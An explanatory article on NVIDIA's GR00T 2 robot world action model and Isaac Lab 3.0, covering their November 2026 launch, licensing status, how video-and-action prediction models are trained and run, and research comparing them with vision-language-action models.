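# NVIDIA's GR00T 2 Robot Model and Isaac Lab 3.0: What Was Launched in November 2026 and What the Evidence Shows

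## What NVIDIA announced in Austin and the background to it

GR00T 2 is a neural network that controls robots, and Isaac Lab 3.0 is a software framework for training robots in simulation. NVIDIA, the American company best known for the chips that much of the AI industry uses, presented both on 9 November 2026 at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL), an academic meeting in Austin, Texas.

GR00T 2 is meant as a general starting point. NVIDIA has trained it on a large body of human and robot recordings, so a company only has to adapt it to its own robot and task. Much of that adapting can happen in Isaac Lab, which NVIDIA describes as a framework that simplifies the common routines of robot-learning research. Its main attraction is that an engineer can run thousands of simulated robots in parallel, let them practise, and check the results before moving a physical one. *Practice Makes Precise*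 (Docca, 2026), NVIDIA's own account of the launch, reports that researchers once used simulation mainly to teach robots to walk and roll, and now also use it to teach them to align gears, connect cables and assemble small components.

Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, gave the talk. According to 易 (2026) in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, Fan opened by joking that winter was coming for robotics researchers because general reasoning models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now control robots directly, and ended by declaring that summer had arrived. 易 adds that many people missed the launch because Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's founder and chief executive, resigned three days later and that news took up everyone's attention. The Robot Report, a trade publication, covered the announcement on the day of the launch in *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac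 Lab 3.0 at CoRL* (2026), which lists partners including Ambi Robotics, FieldAI, Flexion, Skild AI and RLWRLD.

### The basic concepts

A company called MicroAGI is using GR00T 2 to swap Ethernet cables, a task in which a robot arm has to plug a cable into a socket. The arm's cameras deliver images many times a second, and sensors in its joints measure their angles. A program called the *policy*, now usually a neural network, turns this data into the next movement. Many policies predict an *action chunk*, a short sequence of movements such as the half second that brings the plug up to the socket, rather than one tiny movement at a time. The arm carries out the chunk before or while the policy computes another.

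An arm with a two-fingered gripper and a humanoid with five-fingered hands need different joint movements to push in the same plug. Roboticists call a particular robot body, with its own arms, hands, joints and cameras, an *embodiment*. A policy that works well on one embodiment normally needs more training to work on another.

Policies usually learn from *demonstrations*, which are recorded examples of someone or something doing the task. In *teleoperation*, a person steers the arm remotely, plugging in the cable again and again, while a computer records the camera images and the arm's exact movements. A policy can learn directly from these recordings, but each hour of recording takes an hour of an operator's time and an hour of a robot's. *GR00T N1* (2025), the paper that introduced the first model in the series, lists the cost and slowness of collecting humanoid data among the main difficulties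 in building a general robot model. *Egocentric video*, filmed from the point of view of the person doing the task, is much easier to collect, but it shows human hands pushing in the plug and contains no robot movements for a policy to simply copy.

GR00T 2 is a *world action model* (WAM), while the earlier GR00T N1 models are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs). A VLA takes images and a written instruction, such as "plug the blue cable into port 4", and outputs robot movements. A WAM predicts future video along with the movements. For the cable, it would output the arm's motion and the images the cameras should record as the plug meets the socket.

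Suppose the model has not been trained on this particular job. If the engineer types the instruction and lets the arm try, the attempt is *zero-shot*, meaning the model has had no demonstrations of that task. If the arm fumbles, the engineer can turn to *post-training*, which trains the model further for a particular robot or task. Post-training might use a handful of new demonstrations, *reinforcement learning*, or both. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error. It earns a reward when, say, the plug clicks into place, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to earn more.

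Trial and error can take many thousands of attempts, which would be slow on a real arm and would ruin many connectors, so engineers do much of it in simulation. A *physics engine* is the software that computes how simulated bodies move, touch and deform. Its *solver* is the numerical method that computes the forces and motion at each small time step. Cables are hard for a solver to handle because they bend everywhere along their length, whereas most robot parts are rigid. If the simulated cable is slightly too stiff, or the simulated socket tolerates slightly more error than a real one, the policy may learn a way of inserting the plug that fails on the physical arm. The loss of performance in moving from simulation to a physical robot is called the *sim-to-real gap*.

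There are two ways to score the arm, and they can give very different impressions. The *success rate* is the share of attempts that the robot fully completes. *Task progress* is the average share of a task's steps that it completes. The cable job, for example, can be divided into four steps: pick up the cable, carry it to the panel, line it up, and push it in. An arm that always completes the first three steps but never the last has a task progress of 75% and a success rate of zero.

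### The GR00T models from N1 to N1.7

NVIDIA introduced GR00T in 2024 as a platform for robot foundation models (Rojas, 2026, *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design*). A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and others then adapt to their own purposes. The first GR00T model, N1, came out in March 2025, and NVIDIA billed it as the world's first open foundation model for humanoid robots.

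N1 has two parts. A vision-language model, a network that handles both pictures and text, encodes the camera images and the instruction. A diffusion transformer then produces the movements. It starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the vision-language model's output and the robot's current state, until a usable action chunk remains. N1.5 and N1.7 keep this general design.

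N1.5 came next, on 11 June 2025. For NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* (2025), researchers told a physical humanoid, the GR-1, to place a specified one of two fruits on a plate. N1 reliably put some fruit on the plate, but it followed the instruction only 46.6% of the time. N1.5 followed it 93.3% of the time, and the overall success rate rose from 43.3% to 83.0%. These are NVIDIA's own tests on a simple task, but the improvement is large, and most of it comes from understanding the instruction rather than from skill with the hands.

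NVIDIA attributes part of the improvement to an extra training objective called FLARE, short for Future Latent Representation Alignment. While learning to output movements, N1.5 also had to match a compressed numerical description of a future observation, rather than generate the future images themselves. FLARE also let the researchers use human video. N1.5 had a zero-shot success rate of 15% in picking and placing ten objects that were absent from its original training. This rose to 55% after post-training that included human videos of such objects. The GR00T line therefore already had the two most prominent ideas in the GR00T 2 launch, predicting the future and learning from video of people, in a more modest form seventeen months earlier. GR00T 2 differs in using a single diffusion transformer to predict both the future images and the movements.

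In early 2026 NVIDIA released N1.6 on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, and described it as a VLA for humanoids with full-body control and better reasoning about context. N1.7 followed in the spring. It has 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and NVIDIA (2026) names two main changes from N1.6: a newer vision-language model and different training data. NVIDIA had trained N1.6 on a few thousand hours of robot teleoperation, but used 20,854 hours of human egocentric video for N1.7. GR00T 2 uses far more human video, about 403,000 hours according to 易, or roughly nineteen times as much as N1.7.

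### Whether "GR00T N2" is GR00T 2

Another name, GR00T N2, appeared in spring 2026, when Huang previewed a model by that name at GTC, NVIDIA's developer conference. NVIDIA described it as a next-generation robot foundation model with a new world action model architecture, based on a research project called DreamZero, and said it was due by the end of the year. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported the preview in similar terms.

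N2 very probably became GR00T 2, though NVIDIA does not seem to have said so publicly. Both are NVIDIA's successor to the N1 series, both are world action models, and the December date for GR00T 2's weights fits the deadline NVIDIA set for N2. However, NVIDIA linked N2 to DreamZero, whereas Docca describes GR00T 2 as built on Cosmos, NVIDIA's family of models for simulating and reasoning about the physical world. The two descriptions are compatible, but the engineers may also have rebuilt much of the model between spring and autumn.

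In the spring, NVIDIA claimed that N2 succeeded at new tasks in new environments more than twice as often as leading VLAs, and that it ranked first on two benchmarks, MolmoSpaces and RoboArena. Those claims apply to whatever model NVIDIA was running at the time of the preview. They should not be quoted as results for GR00T 2, for which NVIDIA published separate figures in November.

### When Isaac Lab 3.0 came out

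The Robot Report wrote on 9 November that NVIDIA had introduced GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 "today", but the finished version of Isaac Lab 3.0 had by then been available for almost three weeks, and test versions for longer.

The first beta of Isaac Lab 3.0 came out earlier in 2026. The project's version list, Isaac Lab's *Releases* (2026), describes it as a ground-up overhaul and warns users to expect breaking changes, error messages and, in some cases, slower performance. NVIDIA later offered a second beta through its software catalogue. On 21 October, NVIDIA announced a large expansion of its Isaac robotics platform at GTC Berlin. The most visible item was a humanoid for researchers, the Agile ONE SN from the German company Agile Robots, but the expansion also included Isaac Lab 3.0. A Chinese news report from the same day, 凤凰网科技's *英伟达扩展机器人平台，人形机器人参考平台计划明年初推出* (2026), described the software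 as officially available. A week later, 杨 (2026), in *英伟达升级 Isaac 机器人平台，联合思灵推出人形参考平台 Agile ONE SN*, called it generally available, which usually means that software has left testing.

These reports are all based on the same NVIDIA announcement, so they do not independently confirm it, but the launch post from Austin is consistent with them. In the post, Docca calls Isaac Lab 3.0 the "latest release" and links to a version tagged "v3.0.0", with no beta label. NVIDIA therefore probably released betas earlier in the year, announced the full release on 21 October, and presented it again to robot-learning researchers on 9 November, alongside GR00T 2, which was new.

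### What is open, and on what terms

NVIDIA calls both products open, and for Isaac Lab the description is straightforward. Mittal, Guo and colleagues state in their paper *Isaac Lab* that the framework is open source, and they point readers to the code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. NVIDIA also distributes Isaac Lab as a container, a bundle with everything needed to run it, but anyone who downloaded the container for the second beta had to accept NVIDIA's terms for Isaac Sim, the company's robot simulator.

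When Docca called GR00T 2 an "open frontier world action model" on 9 November, the public could get only some of the training data. A model's openness can also involve its weights (the parameter values learned in training), the code for running and training it, and a licence covering what others may do with all of these. According to 易, NVIDIA had released 100,000 hours of egocentric human video and planned to release the weights, the code and the instructions for adapting the model in December.

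The 100,000 hours released to other researchers are nearly five times the human video used to train N1.7, but only about a quarter of what NVIDIA used for GR00T 2, if 易's total is right. Docca's post links the released video to a dataset called Human 1M, which contains synchronised video from three viewpoints and three-dimensional hand tracking. 凤凰网科技 reported in October that the full dataset was open only to partners in the Cosmos Coalition, a group that works with NVIDIA on its Cosmos models. An outside laboratory could therefore train its own model on the public portion, but could not repeat NVIDIA's training run to check the result.

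*Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* (Maldonado, 2026) reported on 18 November that the weights would arrive in December and that NVIDIA had not yet attached a licence. On 1 December, at another GTC in Washington, NVIDIA included GR00T 2 in a long announcement of open models, most prominently its Nemotron 4 language models. The summary of that announcement repeats the description from Austin that GR00T 2 learns dexterous skills from human demonstrations, transfers them across robot bodies and performs tasks with many steps. It includes no licence or download for the model. On the evidence up to 5 December, the weights had not been released. This has a precedent, since NVIDIA also published its results for N1.5 before the model, with a note that the release would follow shortly. But until the weights are out, nobody can test GR00T 2 without NVIDIA's cooperation. Nexuni,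 Foxconn and Siemens evidently have that cooperation already, since Docca mentions that they are trying the model out.

The missing licence matters in practice, as the history of N1.7 shows. When NVIDIA announced that model on its developer forum, in a post titled *EARLY ACCESS*, it promised that commercial licensing would remove a "licensing barrier" for people who had been working with GR00T in research or prototypes and wanted to deploy it. A company could therefore have the earlier weights and still face a legal obstacle to using them in a factory.

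Even N1.7's licence terms caused some confusion. A Hugging Face user, hrayo712, pointed out in *License not Apache 2.0 ?* that the GitHub page gave the licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, while the page for the model's weights named the NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement. Perhaps NVIDIA meant the first for the code and the second for the weights, which is a common arrangement. Either licence would permit commercial use. NVIDIA's agreement also allows others to create and distribute derivative models, which would cover a version of N1.7 post-trained to plug in cables.

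Releasing GR00T 2 under the same agreement would be natural for NVIDIA, but the company has made no publicly known commitment to do so. For now, N1.7 remains the practical choice for developers who want to download a GR00T model and start work. Among the workflows NVIDIA published in October, the one for improving a GR00T model through reinforcement learning was for N1.7.

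## World action models: predicting video and movement together

GR00T N1.7 is a VLA and GR00T 2 is a WAM, and the difference lies in what each network learns to predict. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, use a compact notation for it. Let $o$ stand for the robot's current camera images, $l$ for the written instruction and $a_{1:H}$ for an action chunk, the next $H$ movements in order. The expression $p(x \mid y)$ means the probability of $x$ given $y$. A VLA learns

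$$p(a_{1:H} \mid o, l),$$

or how likely each possible chunk of movements is, given the images and the instruction. A WAM also has to predict $v_{1:T}$, the next $T$ camera images, so it learns

$$p(v_{1:T},\, a_{1:H} \mid o, l).$$

Both kinds of model usually also take the robot's joint angles as input, which the formulas omit. Probabilities are useful because a task often has several good solutions. An arm can go round a mug on the left or right, but a network that output the average of the two paths would knock the mug over.

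The rules of probability allow the WAM's formula to be split in two:

$$p(v_{1:T},\, a_{1:H} \mid o, l) = p(a_{1:H} \mid v_{1:T}, o, l)\; p(v_{1:T} \mid o, l).$$

The factor $p(v_{1:T} \mid o, l)$ is video prediction, which describes what the cameras will probably record next if the robot does as instructed. The other factor, which roboticists call *inverse dynamics*, describes which movements would turn the present scene into the predicted one. Some WAMs use a separate network for each factor, while GR00T 2 uses one network for both.

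Averaging the inverse-dynamics factor over all possible futures gives $p(a_{1:H} \mid o, l)$, the same distribution a VLA learns. In principle, then, a WAM is no more expressive than a VLA. Its supporters are betting that predicting video makes the same policy easier to learn and lets it learn from cheaper data.

VLAs and WAMs also build on different pretrained models. A VLA usually starts from a vision-language model trained on still images and text. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* that this gives a VLA a good grasp of what to do but a poor grasp of how to do it. A VLA can move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift because its vision-language model can recognise her and it has learned to move cans from robot data. But it will fail to untie a shoelace if the robot data has no examples of that movement. A WAM starts from a video generator,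 which has already learned from many clips of things moving.

### One control cycle, step by step

Ye and colleagues' paper introducing DreamZero, the research project behind the GR00T N2 preview, is NVIDIA's closest detailed description of a single-network design like GR00T 2's. DreamZero has 14 billion parameters. GR00T 2's cycle probably has the same general form as DreamZero's, described below, though the sizes and timings may differ.

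1. The cameras deliver their images. The software joins the views into one picture, and an encoder compresses it into *latents*, a much smaller set of numbers that preserves most of the content. Other encoders convert the instruction and the joint angles into numbers as well.
2. The software fills the places for the future video and the future movements with random noise.
3. The diffusion transformer looks at the noisy video, the noisy movements and the clean record of the recent past. It estimates how to change each noisy number to make the whole look more like a real recording. The software makes part of that change and runs the network again, up to 16 times in the basic version. Because video and movements pass through the network together, each can affect the other.
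4. The software smooths the finished movements and sends them to the robot. For a two-armed robot, one chunk has 48 movements at 30 per second, which lasts 1.6 seconds.
5. The cameras record what really happens. The software throws away the predicted video and puts the real images in its place, and the next cycle starts from them.

The last step prevents errors from accumulating as they do in ordinary video generators. A generator that continues its own output builds on its mistakes, so a long clip gradually becomes incoherent. A robot gets new real images every cycle, so an error in one prediction does not carry into the next.

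### The training objective

Ye and colleagues train DreamZero by *flow matching*, a common way of training diffusion models. WAMs are generally trained this way, though NVIDIA may have modified the method for GR00T 2.

Take a recording of a robot at work. Let $z$ be the latents of a stretch of its video and $a$ the movements that go with it. Draw random noise of the same size, $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_a$, and pick a number $t$ between 0 and 1. Then mix recording and noise:

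$$z^{(t)} = t\,z + (1-t)\,\epsilon_z, \qquad a^{(t)} = t\,a + (1-t)\,\epsilon_a.$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $t=1$ it is the clean recording. The network, $u_\theta$, receives the mixture and has to output the direction from the noise to the recording. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, w(t)\, \big\| u_\theta\big(z^{(t)}, a^{(t)}, t;\, C, l, q\big) - \big[\,z-\epsilon_z,\; a-\epsilon_a\,\big] \big\|^2 \Big].$$

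Here $C$ is the clean video and movements from earlier in the recording, $l$ is again the instruction, and $q$ is the set of joint readings. The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of squared errors, and $w(t)$ sets how much each noise level counts. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many recordings, noise samples and values of $t$.

Suppose, for example, that the recorded movement of one joint is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4. At $t = 0.25$ the mixture is $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times (-0.4) = -0.1$, and the correct estimate is $0.8 - (-0.4) = 1.2$. Adding the remaining three quarters of 1.2 to the mixture gives $-0.1 + 0.75 \times 1.2 = 0.8$, the recorded movement. At run time there is no recording, so the software starts from pure noise and follows the network's estimates.

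Yuan and colleagues write the loss as $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{vid}}$, where the first term measures errors in the movements, the second measures errors in the video, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. An engineer can leave out $\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$ to train on clips that have no robot movements, such as video of a person's hands. A researcher can set $\lambda$ to zero to test what the video prediction contributes.

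### What GR00T 2 takes from Cosmos

Docca's launch post doesn't give a version number for the Cosmos model underneath GR00T 2, but Cosmos 3 is the most likely candidate. *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (Joshi, 2026) presented new members of that family on 5 November, four days before the launch in Austin. According to a Build Fast with AI blog post, Cosmos 3 accepts and produces sequences of actions as well as text, images, video and sound, which would make it a convenient base for a WAM. But NVIDIA must have started training GR00T 2 well before November, and it could have used an earlier version of Cosmos.

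DreamZero is a WAM built on Wan2.1, an open video generator from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than on Cosmos. Ye and colleagues kept Wan's design almost unchanged, adding only small encoders for joint readings and movements and a decoder that outputs movements. They froze the parts that compress images and encode text, and trained the rest further on robot data. Nearly everything the finished policy had learned about how cloth folds or liquid pours therefore came from Wan.

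The robot's performance depends heavily on the quality of this base. On easy pick-and-place tasks, the 14-billion-parameter version of DreamZero reached 50% task progress, compared with 21% for the 5-billion-parameter version. The smaller model tended to produce videos of things that could not happen, and the robot then acted on them.

The Cosmos 3 models in Joshi's post are simulators. A person or a policy supplies the movements, and the model generates the video that should follow, whereas a WAM such as GR00T 2 generates the movements itself. *NVIDIA, 행동과 제어 입력에 반응해 다음 장면을 생성하는 Cosmos 3 월드 시뮬레이션* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, explains how NVIDIA made these simulators fast. NVIDIA started with Cosmos3-Nano, a 16-billion-parameter model that generates a whole clip at once, and retrained it to generate short pieces in order, with four denoising steps for each. The version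 for two-armed robots produces 48 small frames a second on one data-centre chip, faster than the video plays. The driving version lost some image quality. Nobody outside NVIDIA can yet tell whether GR00T 2 uses the same techniques, but they address the problem that slows down WAMs.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* that ordinary video generators are an inherently inadequate starting point for robot models. They point out that the compression in such a generator aims to preserve how things look, rather than how they move or what they are. The generator also usually processes all the frames of a clip together, so early frames can depend on later ones, whereas a robot can't see future frames. Engineers can retrain the model to run strictly forwards in time, but they have to use scarce robot data, and the model may forget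 some of what it learned from the web.

Their model, LingBot-VA 2.0, comes from the robotics company Robbyant and runs forwards from the start of its training. It also learns from unlabelled video by generating its own action labels. One small network compares two successive frames and compresses the change between them into a short code. Another reconstructs the later frame from the earlier one and the code. The code is too short to contain a whole picture, so it tends to capture whatever moved. Zhang and colleagues report that the new model clearly beats the first LingBot-VA, which they had adapted from a generic video model. This supports their argument, though the two models also differ in several other ways, including how they divide up the computation. If they are right, GR00T 2's reliance on Cosmos is convenient but has a drawback, at least to the extent that Cosmos resembles the generators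 they criticise.

### What predicting the video adds: a part and a slot

易 explains GR00T 2 with the example of a robot putting a part into a slot when the part is two millimetres too far to the left. Two training recordings begin much like this. In one, the part was lined up properly and slid in. In the other, it was slightly off, hit the rim and tilted. For the first few tenths of a second, the operator's arm moved almost identically in both, straight down. A VLA that learns only from the movements therefore learns nearly the same thing from both recordings, and little about how to account for the two-millimetre error. The images, however, soon become very different. A WAM has to predict whether the part sinks into the slot or stops at the rim, and it cannot do this well without taking the misalignment into account.

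At run time, the model generates the video and the movements together. If the emerging video shows the part going in, the matching movements are a small shift to the right and then a descent. This is what Ye and colleagues mean when they call video prediction an implicit visual planner.

The same coupling means that the robot carries out the predicted video even when it is wrong. Ye and colleagues found that this caused most of DreamZero's failures. If the model wrongly predicts that a misaligned part will slip in, the arm will press it against the rim until new images arrive. The video also contains no information about force, and at five frames a second, a contact may begin and end between frames. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that DreamZero struggles with jobs that need sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key. They attribute this to the limits of imitation and a training set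 that favoured variety over repetition, and they cite another WAM, Cosmos Policy, as a sign that the approach can work at millimetre tolerances. This limitation matters for the delicate assembly that NVIDIA emphasised in Austin.

### The argument for world action models

Supporters of WAMs argue that predicting the consequences of movements teaches a network physics, which makes video without recorded robot movements useful as training data. They also argue that because such video is so varied, the resulting skills carry over better to new situations.

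Yuan and colleagues ran the best-controlled test of whether predicting video helps. They trained the same network with and without the video term in the loss, starting from the same video generator. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark of more than 50 two-armed tasks, the success rate was 91.8% with the video term and 83.8% without it. On LIBERO, a simulated set of 40 simpler tasks, the rates were 97.6% and 93.5%. In a towel-folding test on a physical robot, the version without the video term succeeded only 10% of the time and took longer than any other model tested. Since nothing else differed, learning to predict video evidently teaches the network something useful for acting. It is harder to say whether the network learns physics, because it could also improve by learning to keep track of objects, for example.

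The best model in the towel test, in both success rate and folding speed, was π0.5, a VLA that the American company Physical Intelligence had already trained on a large amount of robot data. Without that earlier training, π0.5 did much worse than the WAMs. So video prediction seems to be one way to make up for a shortage of robot data, and collecting more robot data is another.

Ye and colleagues tested the claim about video without movements. They filmed 12 minutes of people doing nine tasks that DreamZero had never trained on. Training the model further on this footage, with only the video part of the loss, raised its average task progress on the nine tasks from 38.3% to 54.3%. Twenty minutes of video from a different robot raised it to 55.4%. The gains are large for so little footage, but the standard errors are between 7.6 and 10.4 percentage points, so chance could account for a good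 part of them. Because the footage showed the same tasks as the test, the results are evidence that a WAM can learn a task from watching it, but weaker evidence of what a huge collection of miscellaneous human video would do.

VLAs can learn from human video too. NVIDIA trained N1.7, a VLA, on human recordings that included hand tracking, using the hand positions as a substitute for robot movements. WAMs have an advantage because they can also learn from video without hand tracking.

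The main evidence for generalisation is DreamZero's comparison with two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6. All three models trained on the same set of about 500 hours of teleoperation with a two-armed robot, the AgiBot G1, and the VLAs had also trained on thousands of hours of earlier robot data. The researchers then tested the models in places and with objects that were absent from the training data. On ten familiar types of task, DreamZero averaged 62.2% task progress and the better VLA averaged 27.4%. On ten new types, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, the averages were 39.5% and 16.3%. Each average comes from 80 attempts.

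These differences are large, and they are more credible because NVIDIA's own earlier product did worse. But the results depend heavily on whether they measure partial progress or full completion. The team also tested a single-armed robot, the Franka, on 20 tasks whose verbs never occur in its training data. DreamZero made 49% progress but completed only 22.5% of its attempts, compared with completion rates of 12.5% for N1.6 and 7.5% for π0.5. "Zero-shot policies" in the paper's title therefore means that the robot often makes a sensible start on a new task and finishes it about one time in five.

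When Ye and colleagues trained VLAs from scratch on the varied data, the models scored almost zero, even on easy tasks and even when enlarged to match DreamZero's size. This supports the view that VLAs need many repetitions of each task, but it also means the comparison used the kind of data that suits a WAM best. After post-training on 12 to 40 hours of demonstrations for a specific job, DreamZero was clearly better than the VLAs at packing fruit but about equal at folding shirts and clearing tables. A WAM may therefore be less useful for a factory robot that repeats one task thousands of times than for a household robot. VLAs are hardly obsolete, since Google DeepMind (2026) released a new one in July, designed to run on the robot's own computer.

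### Does the robot have to predict the video while it works?

Generating video is by far the slowest part of a WAM's cycle. Yuan and colleagues asked whether the benefit comes from learning to predict video during training or from predicting it at run time. To separate the two, their model, Fast-WAM, predicts both video and movements during training but bases the movements only on the current images. At run time it can therefore skip generating the future video. The large video network processes the current images once, and a smaller network of 1 billion parameters denoises the movements.

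On RoboTwin, skipping video prediction at run time did not lower the score. Fast-WAM scored 91.8%, against 91.3% for a version that generates the video first and 90.6% for a version that denoises video and movements together, as 易 describes for GR00T 2. On LIBERO, Fast-WAM scored up to one point lower than the other versions. It took 190 milliseconds per prediction, against 810 for the version that generates the video first. Yuan and colleagues concluded that video prediction may be useful mainly in training, and that the robot can do without it afterwards.

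Eight months later, *iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026) showed that this conclusion depends heavily on the test. In RoboTwin and LIBERO, the test scenes resemble the training scenes. Kapoor and colleagues used DROID, a varied collection of 95,000 recordings from 564 scenes, to train Fast-WAM and a version that generates the video first, then tested both in entirely new surroundings. They also used LIBERO-PRO, which alters the objects, positions and instructions in LIBERO.

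| Test | No video at run time | Video first, then movements |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin (Yuan and colleagues) | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| LIBERO (Yuan and colleagues) | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| LIBERO-PRO, altered scenes (Kapoor and colleagues) | 44.5% | 51.6% |
| New surroundings, simulated (Kapoor and colleagues) | 9.2% | 96.7% |
| New surroundings, physical robot (Kapoor and colleagues) | 13.3% | 80.0% |

Run-time video matters more as the test moves further from the training data. In one task, a physical robot had to put three blocks into a bowl. Fast-WAM got at least one block in on 80% of its attempts but never all three. It also tended to pick up objects unrelated to the instruction.

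The lack of generated video may not fully explain Fast-WAM's near-total failure. Kapoor and colleagues also ran π0.5, which generates no video either, on the simulated tasks, and it succeeded 65.0% of the time. A policy can evidently cope with new surroundings without predicting them if it has trained on enough robot data. Fast-WAM's failure may have to do with its particular design, or with how it trains on data as varied as DROID. The tests were also small, with three tasks in simulation and three on the physical robot, where each task was attempted 20 times. Even so, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is enough to overturn the general conclusion that robots can skip the prediction.

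Kapoor and colleagues then looked for a way to get the same benefit with less computation. In flow matching, if the images and instruction are fixed, each sample of starting noise leads to one particular future. They trained the video network to predict that future from the noise in a single pass. The movement network receives the video network's internal activity during this pass, not a finished picture. That activity already contains enough information to distinguish one future from another, such as whether the gripper will approach from the left or the right.

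Training is the difficult part because a future generated from random noise may show the gripper going left when the recorded arm went right, which gives the movement network contradictory examples. iWAM therefore runs the jump backwards, from the recorded future to the noise that would have produced it, and trains on that noise. This matching raised success in the DROID simulation from under 3% to 93.3%. On the physical robot, a variant with fewer denoising steps reached 85.0%, with about a sixth of the delay of generating the video first.

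A related result from DreamZero suggests the same thing. When Ye and colleagues directly cut the denoising to a single step, which leaves the video mostly noise, task progress at clearing a table fell from 83% to 52%. They then trained a version called DreamZero-Flash to produce clean movements alongside very noisy video, and task progress recovered to 74%. Apparently, a robot needs to settle on one rough future much more than it needs a sharp picture of it. *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) explores another way to settle on a rough future, in which the model predicts a short sequence of compact action codes instead of images and uses them to guide the movements.

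### Speed, and GR00T 2 Turbo

A basic version of DreamZero takes about 5.7 seconds to compute a chunk that lasts 1.6 seconds, so the robot would spend most of its time standing still. Ye and colleagues cut the computing time to 150 milliseconds, a 38-fold improvement. They split the work between two chips, reused results when successive denoising steps were nearly the same, stored numbers with less precision, and used the single-step Flash version. They also let the robot carry out one chunk while the model computes the next, so the computation only has to finish before the current chunk runs out.

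The result is about seven predictions a second, but on two GB200s, which are data-centre chips. GR00T 2 Turbo, a lighter version of GR00T 2, is NVIDIA's attempt to run a WAM on the robot itself. According to 易, it runs on the Jetson Thor computer inside a G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, and takes about 124 milliseconds per prediction.

| Model | Hardware | Time per prediction |
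|---|---|---|
| DreamZero-Flash (WAM) | two GB200 data-centre chips | about 150 ms |
| Fast-WAM, no video at run time | one RTX 5090D graphics card | 190 ms |
| Fast-WAM variant, video first | one RTX 5090D graphics card | 810 ms |
| GR00T 2 Turbo (WAM) | Jetson Thor, in the robot | about 124 ms |
| GR00T N1.7, optimised (VLA) | Jetson AGX Thor | 39.9 ms |

The N1.7 figure comes from Jetson AI Lab's developer guide, *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, which gives 125 milliseconds for the same model before optimisation. Turbo is therefore about as fast as the unoptimised N1.7 and about three times slower than the optimised version. This is a respectable result for a model that does more work per prediction, and further tuning may improve it. 易 does not specify whether Turbo still denoises video at run time or how much less accurate it is than the full GR00T 2. If Turbo saves time by skipping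 the video, Kapoor and colleagues' results would be a reason to test it carefully in unfamiliar places.

Eight predictions a second would be too few to keep a humanoid on its feet, because a walking robot that starts to tip has to correct itself long before the next prediction arrives. NVIDIA leaves balance to a separate whole-body controller, which runs at a much higher frequency and also carries out Turbo's movements. Turbo sets where the hands and body should go, and the controller computes the joint commands to move them there. A controller running at 50 cycles a second, for instance, would issue about six sets of commands for each prediction.

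The controller can correct a stumble, but it cannot detect that a part has slipped out of the gripper. The robot needs a new prediction from new images to do that, so 124 milliseconds is roughly the shortest time in which it can change its plan for the task. Zhang and colleagues report a peak rate of 225 Hz for LingBot-VA 2.0, but this is the rate of execution while prediction runs in the background, so it should not be compared directly with Turbo's delay. Because LingBot-VA 2.0 predicts and acts in parallel, the images behind each prediction are out of date by the time it is ready. The model therefore uses the latest real image to correct its starting point before it predicts further.

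### Memory, and RoboTTT

A WAM predicts future video but may retain little of the past. DreamZero retains at most 6.6 seconds of past video. Many VLAs retain none and choose each chunk of actions from the current images alone. This limited memory causes problems in long tasks where different stages look alike. For example, a robot tightening four identical screws may tighten one twice and skip another if it has no record of which ones it has done.

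The obvious remedy is to feed the network more of the past, but each prediction then takes more computation as the job gets longer. *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this growth through test-time training (TTT), in which a small part of the network keeps learning while the robot works. The paper was one of two from NVIDIA among the six finalists for the best paper awards at CoRL.

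An ordinary network's parameters stay fixed after training. RoboTTT adds small networks whose parameters, or *fast weights*, change at every time step. Write $W_t$ for the fast weights at step $t$ and $f_W$ for the small network that uses them. From the robot's current state, the main model computes a key $K_t$, a value $V_t$ and a query $Q_t$, three lists of numbers. The fast weights then change so that the small network gets better at producing the value from the key:

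$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\, \nabla_W \big\| f_{W_{t-1}}(K_t) - V_t \big\|^2.$$

The symbol $\nabla_W$ stands for the direction of weight change that increases the error fastest, and $\eta$ sets how far the weights move in the opposite direction. To recall something, the model passes its query $Q_t$ through the updated network, which outputs $f_{W_t}(Q_t)$. The fast weights act as a compressed memory of everything so far. Their size is fixed, so a prediction late in the job takes no longer than one at the start.

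Jiang and colleagues added this memory to GR00T N1.7 and trained it on sequences of up to 8,000 time steps. They tested it on a two-armed robot with three assembly jobs lasting one to five minutes. RoboTTT averaged 79% for task completion, against 42% for plain N1.7 and 56% for a version with a different kind of compressed memory. On the longest job, a toy with ten stages, it completed 2 of 10 attempts, which is far from dependable, though no other model completed any. Scores rose steadily as the training sequences got longer, so Jiang and colleagues see longer memory as a new way to scale up robot models.

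The memory also lets the robot learn within a single session. Given one video of a person building an electrical circuit in a new arrangement, the robot reproduced the circuit in 6 of 10 attempts, while the models without the memory always failed. Jiang and colleagues also trained RoboTTT on recordings of a person correcting the robot's mistakes. The usual method imitates the corrections and discards the mistakes. RoboTTT puts both into its memory but imitates only the corrections, so it learns which correction goes with which mistake and can later apply the corrections without a person's help.

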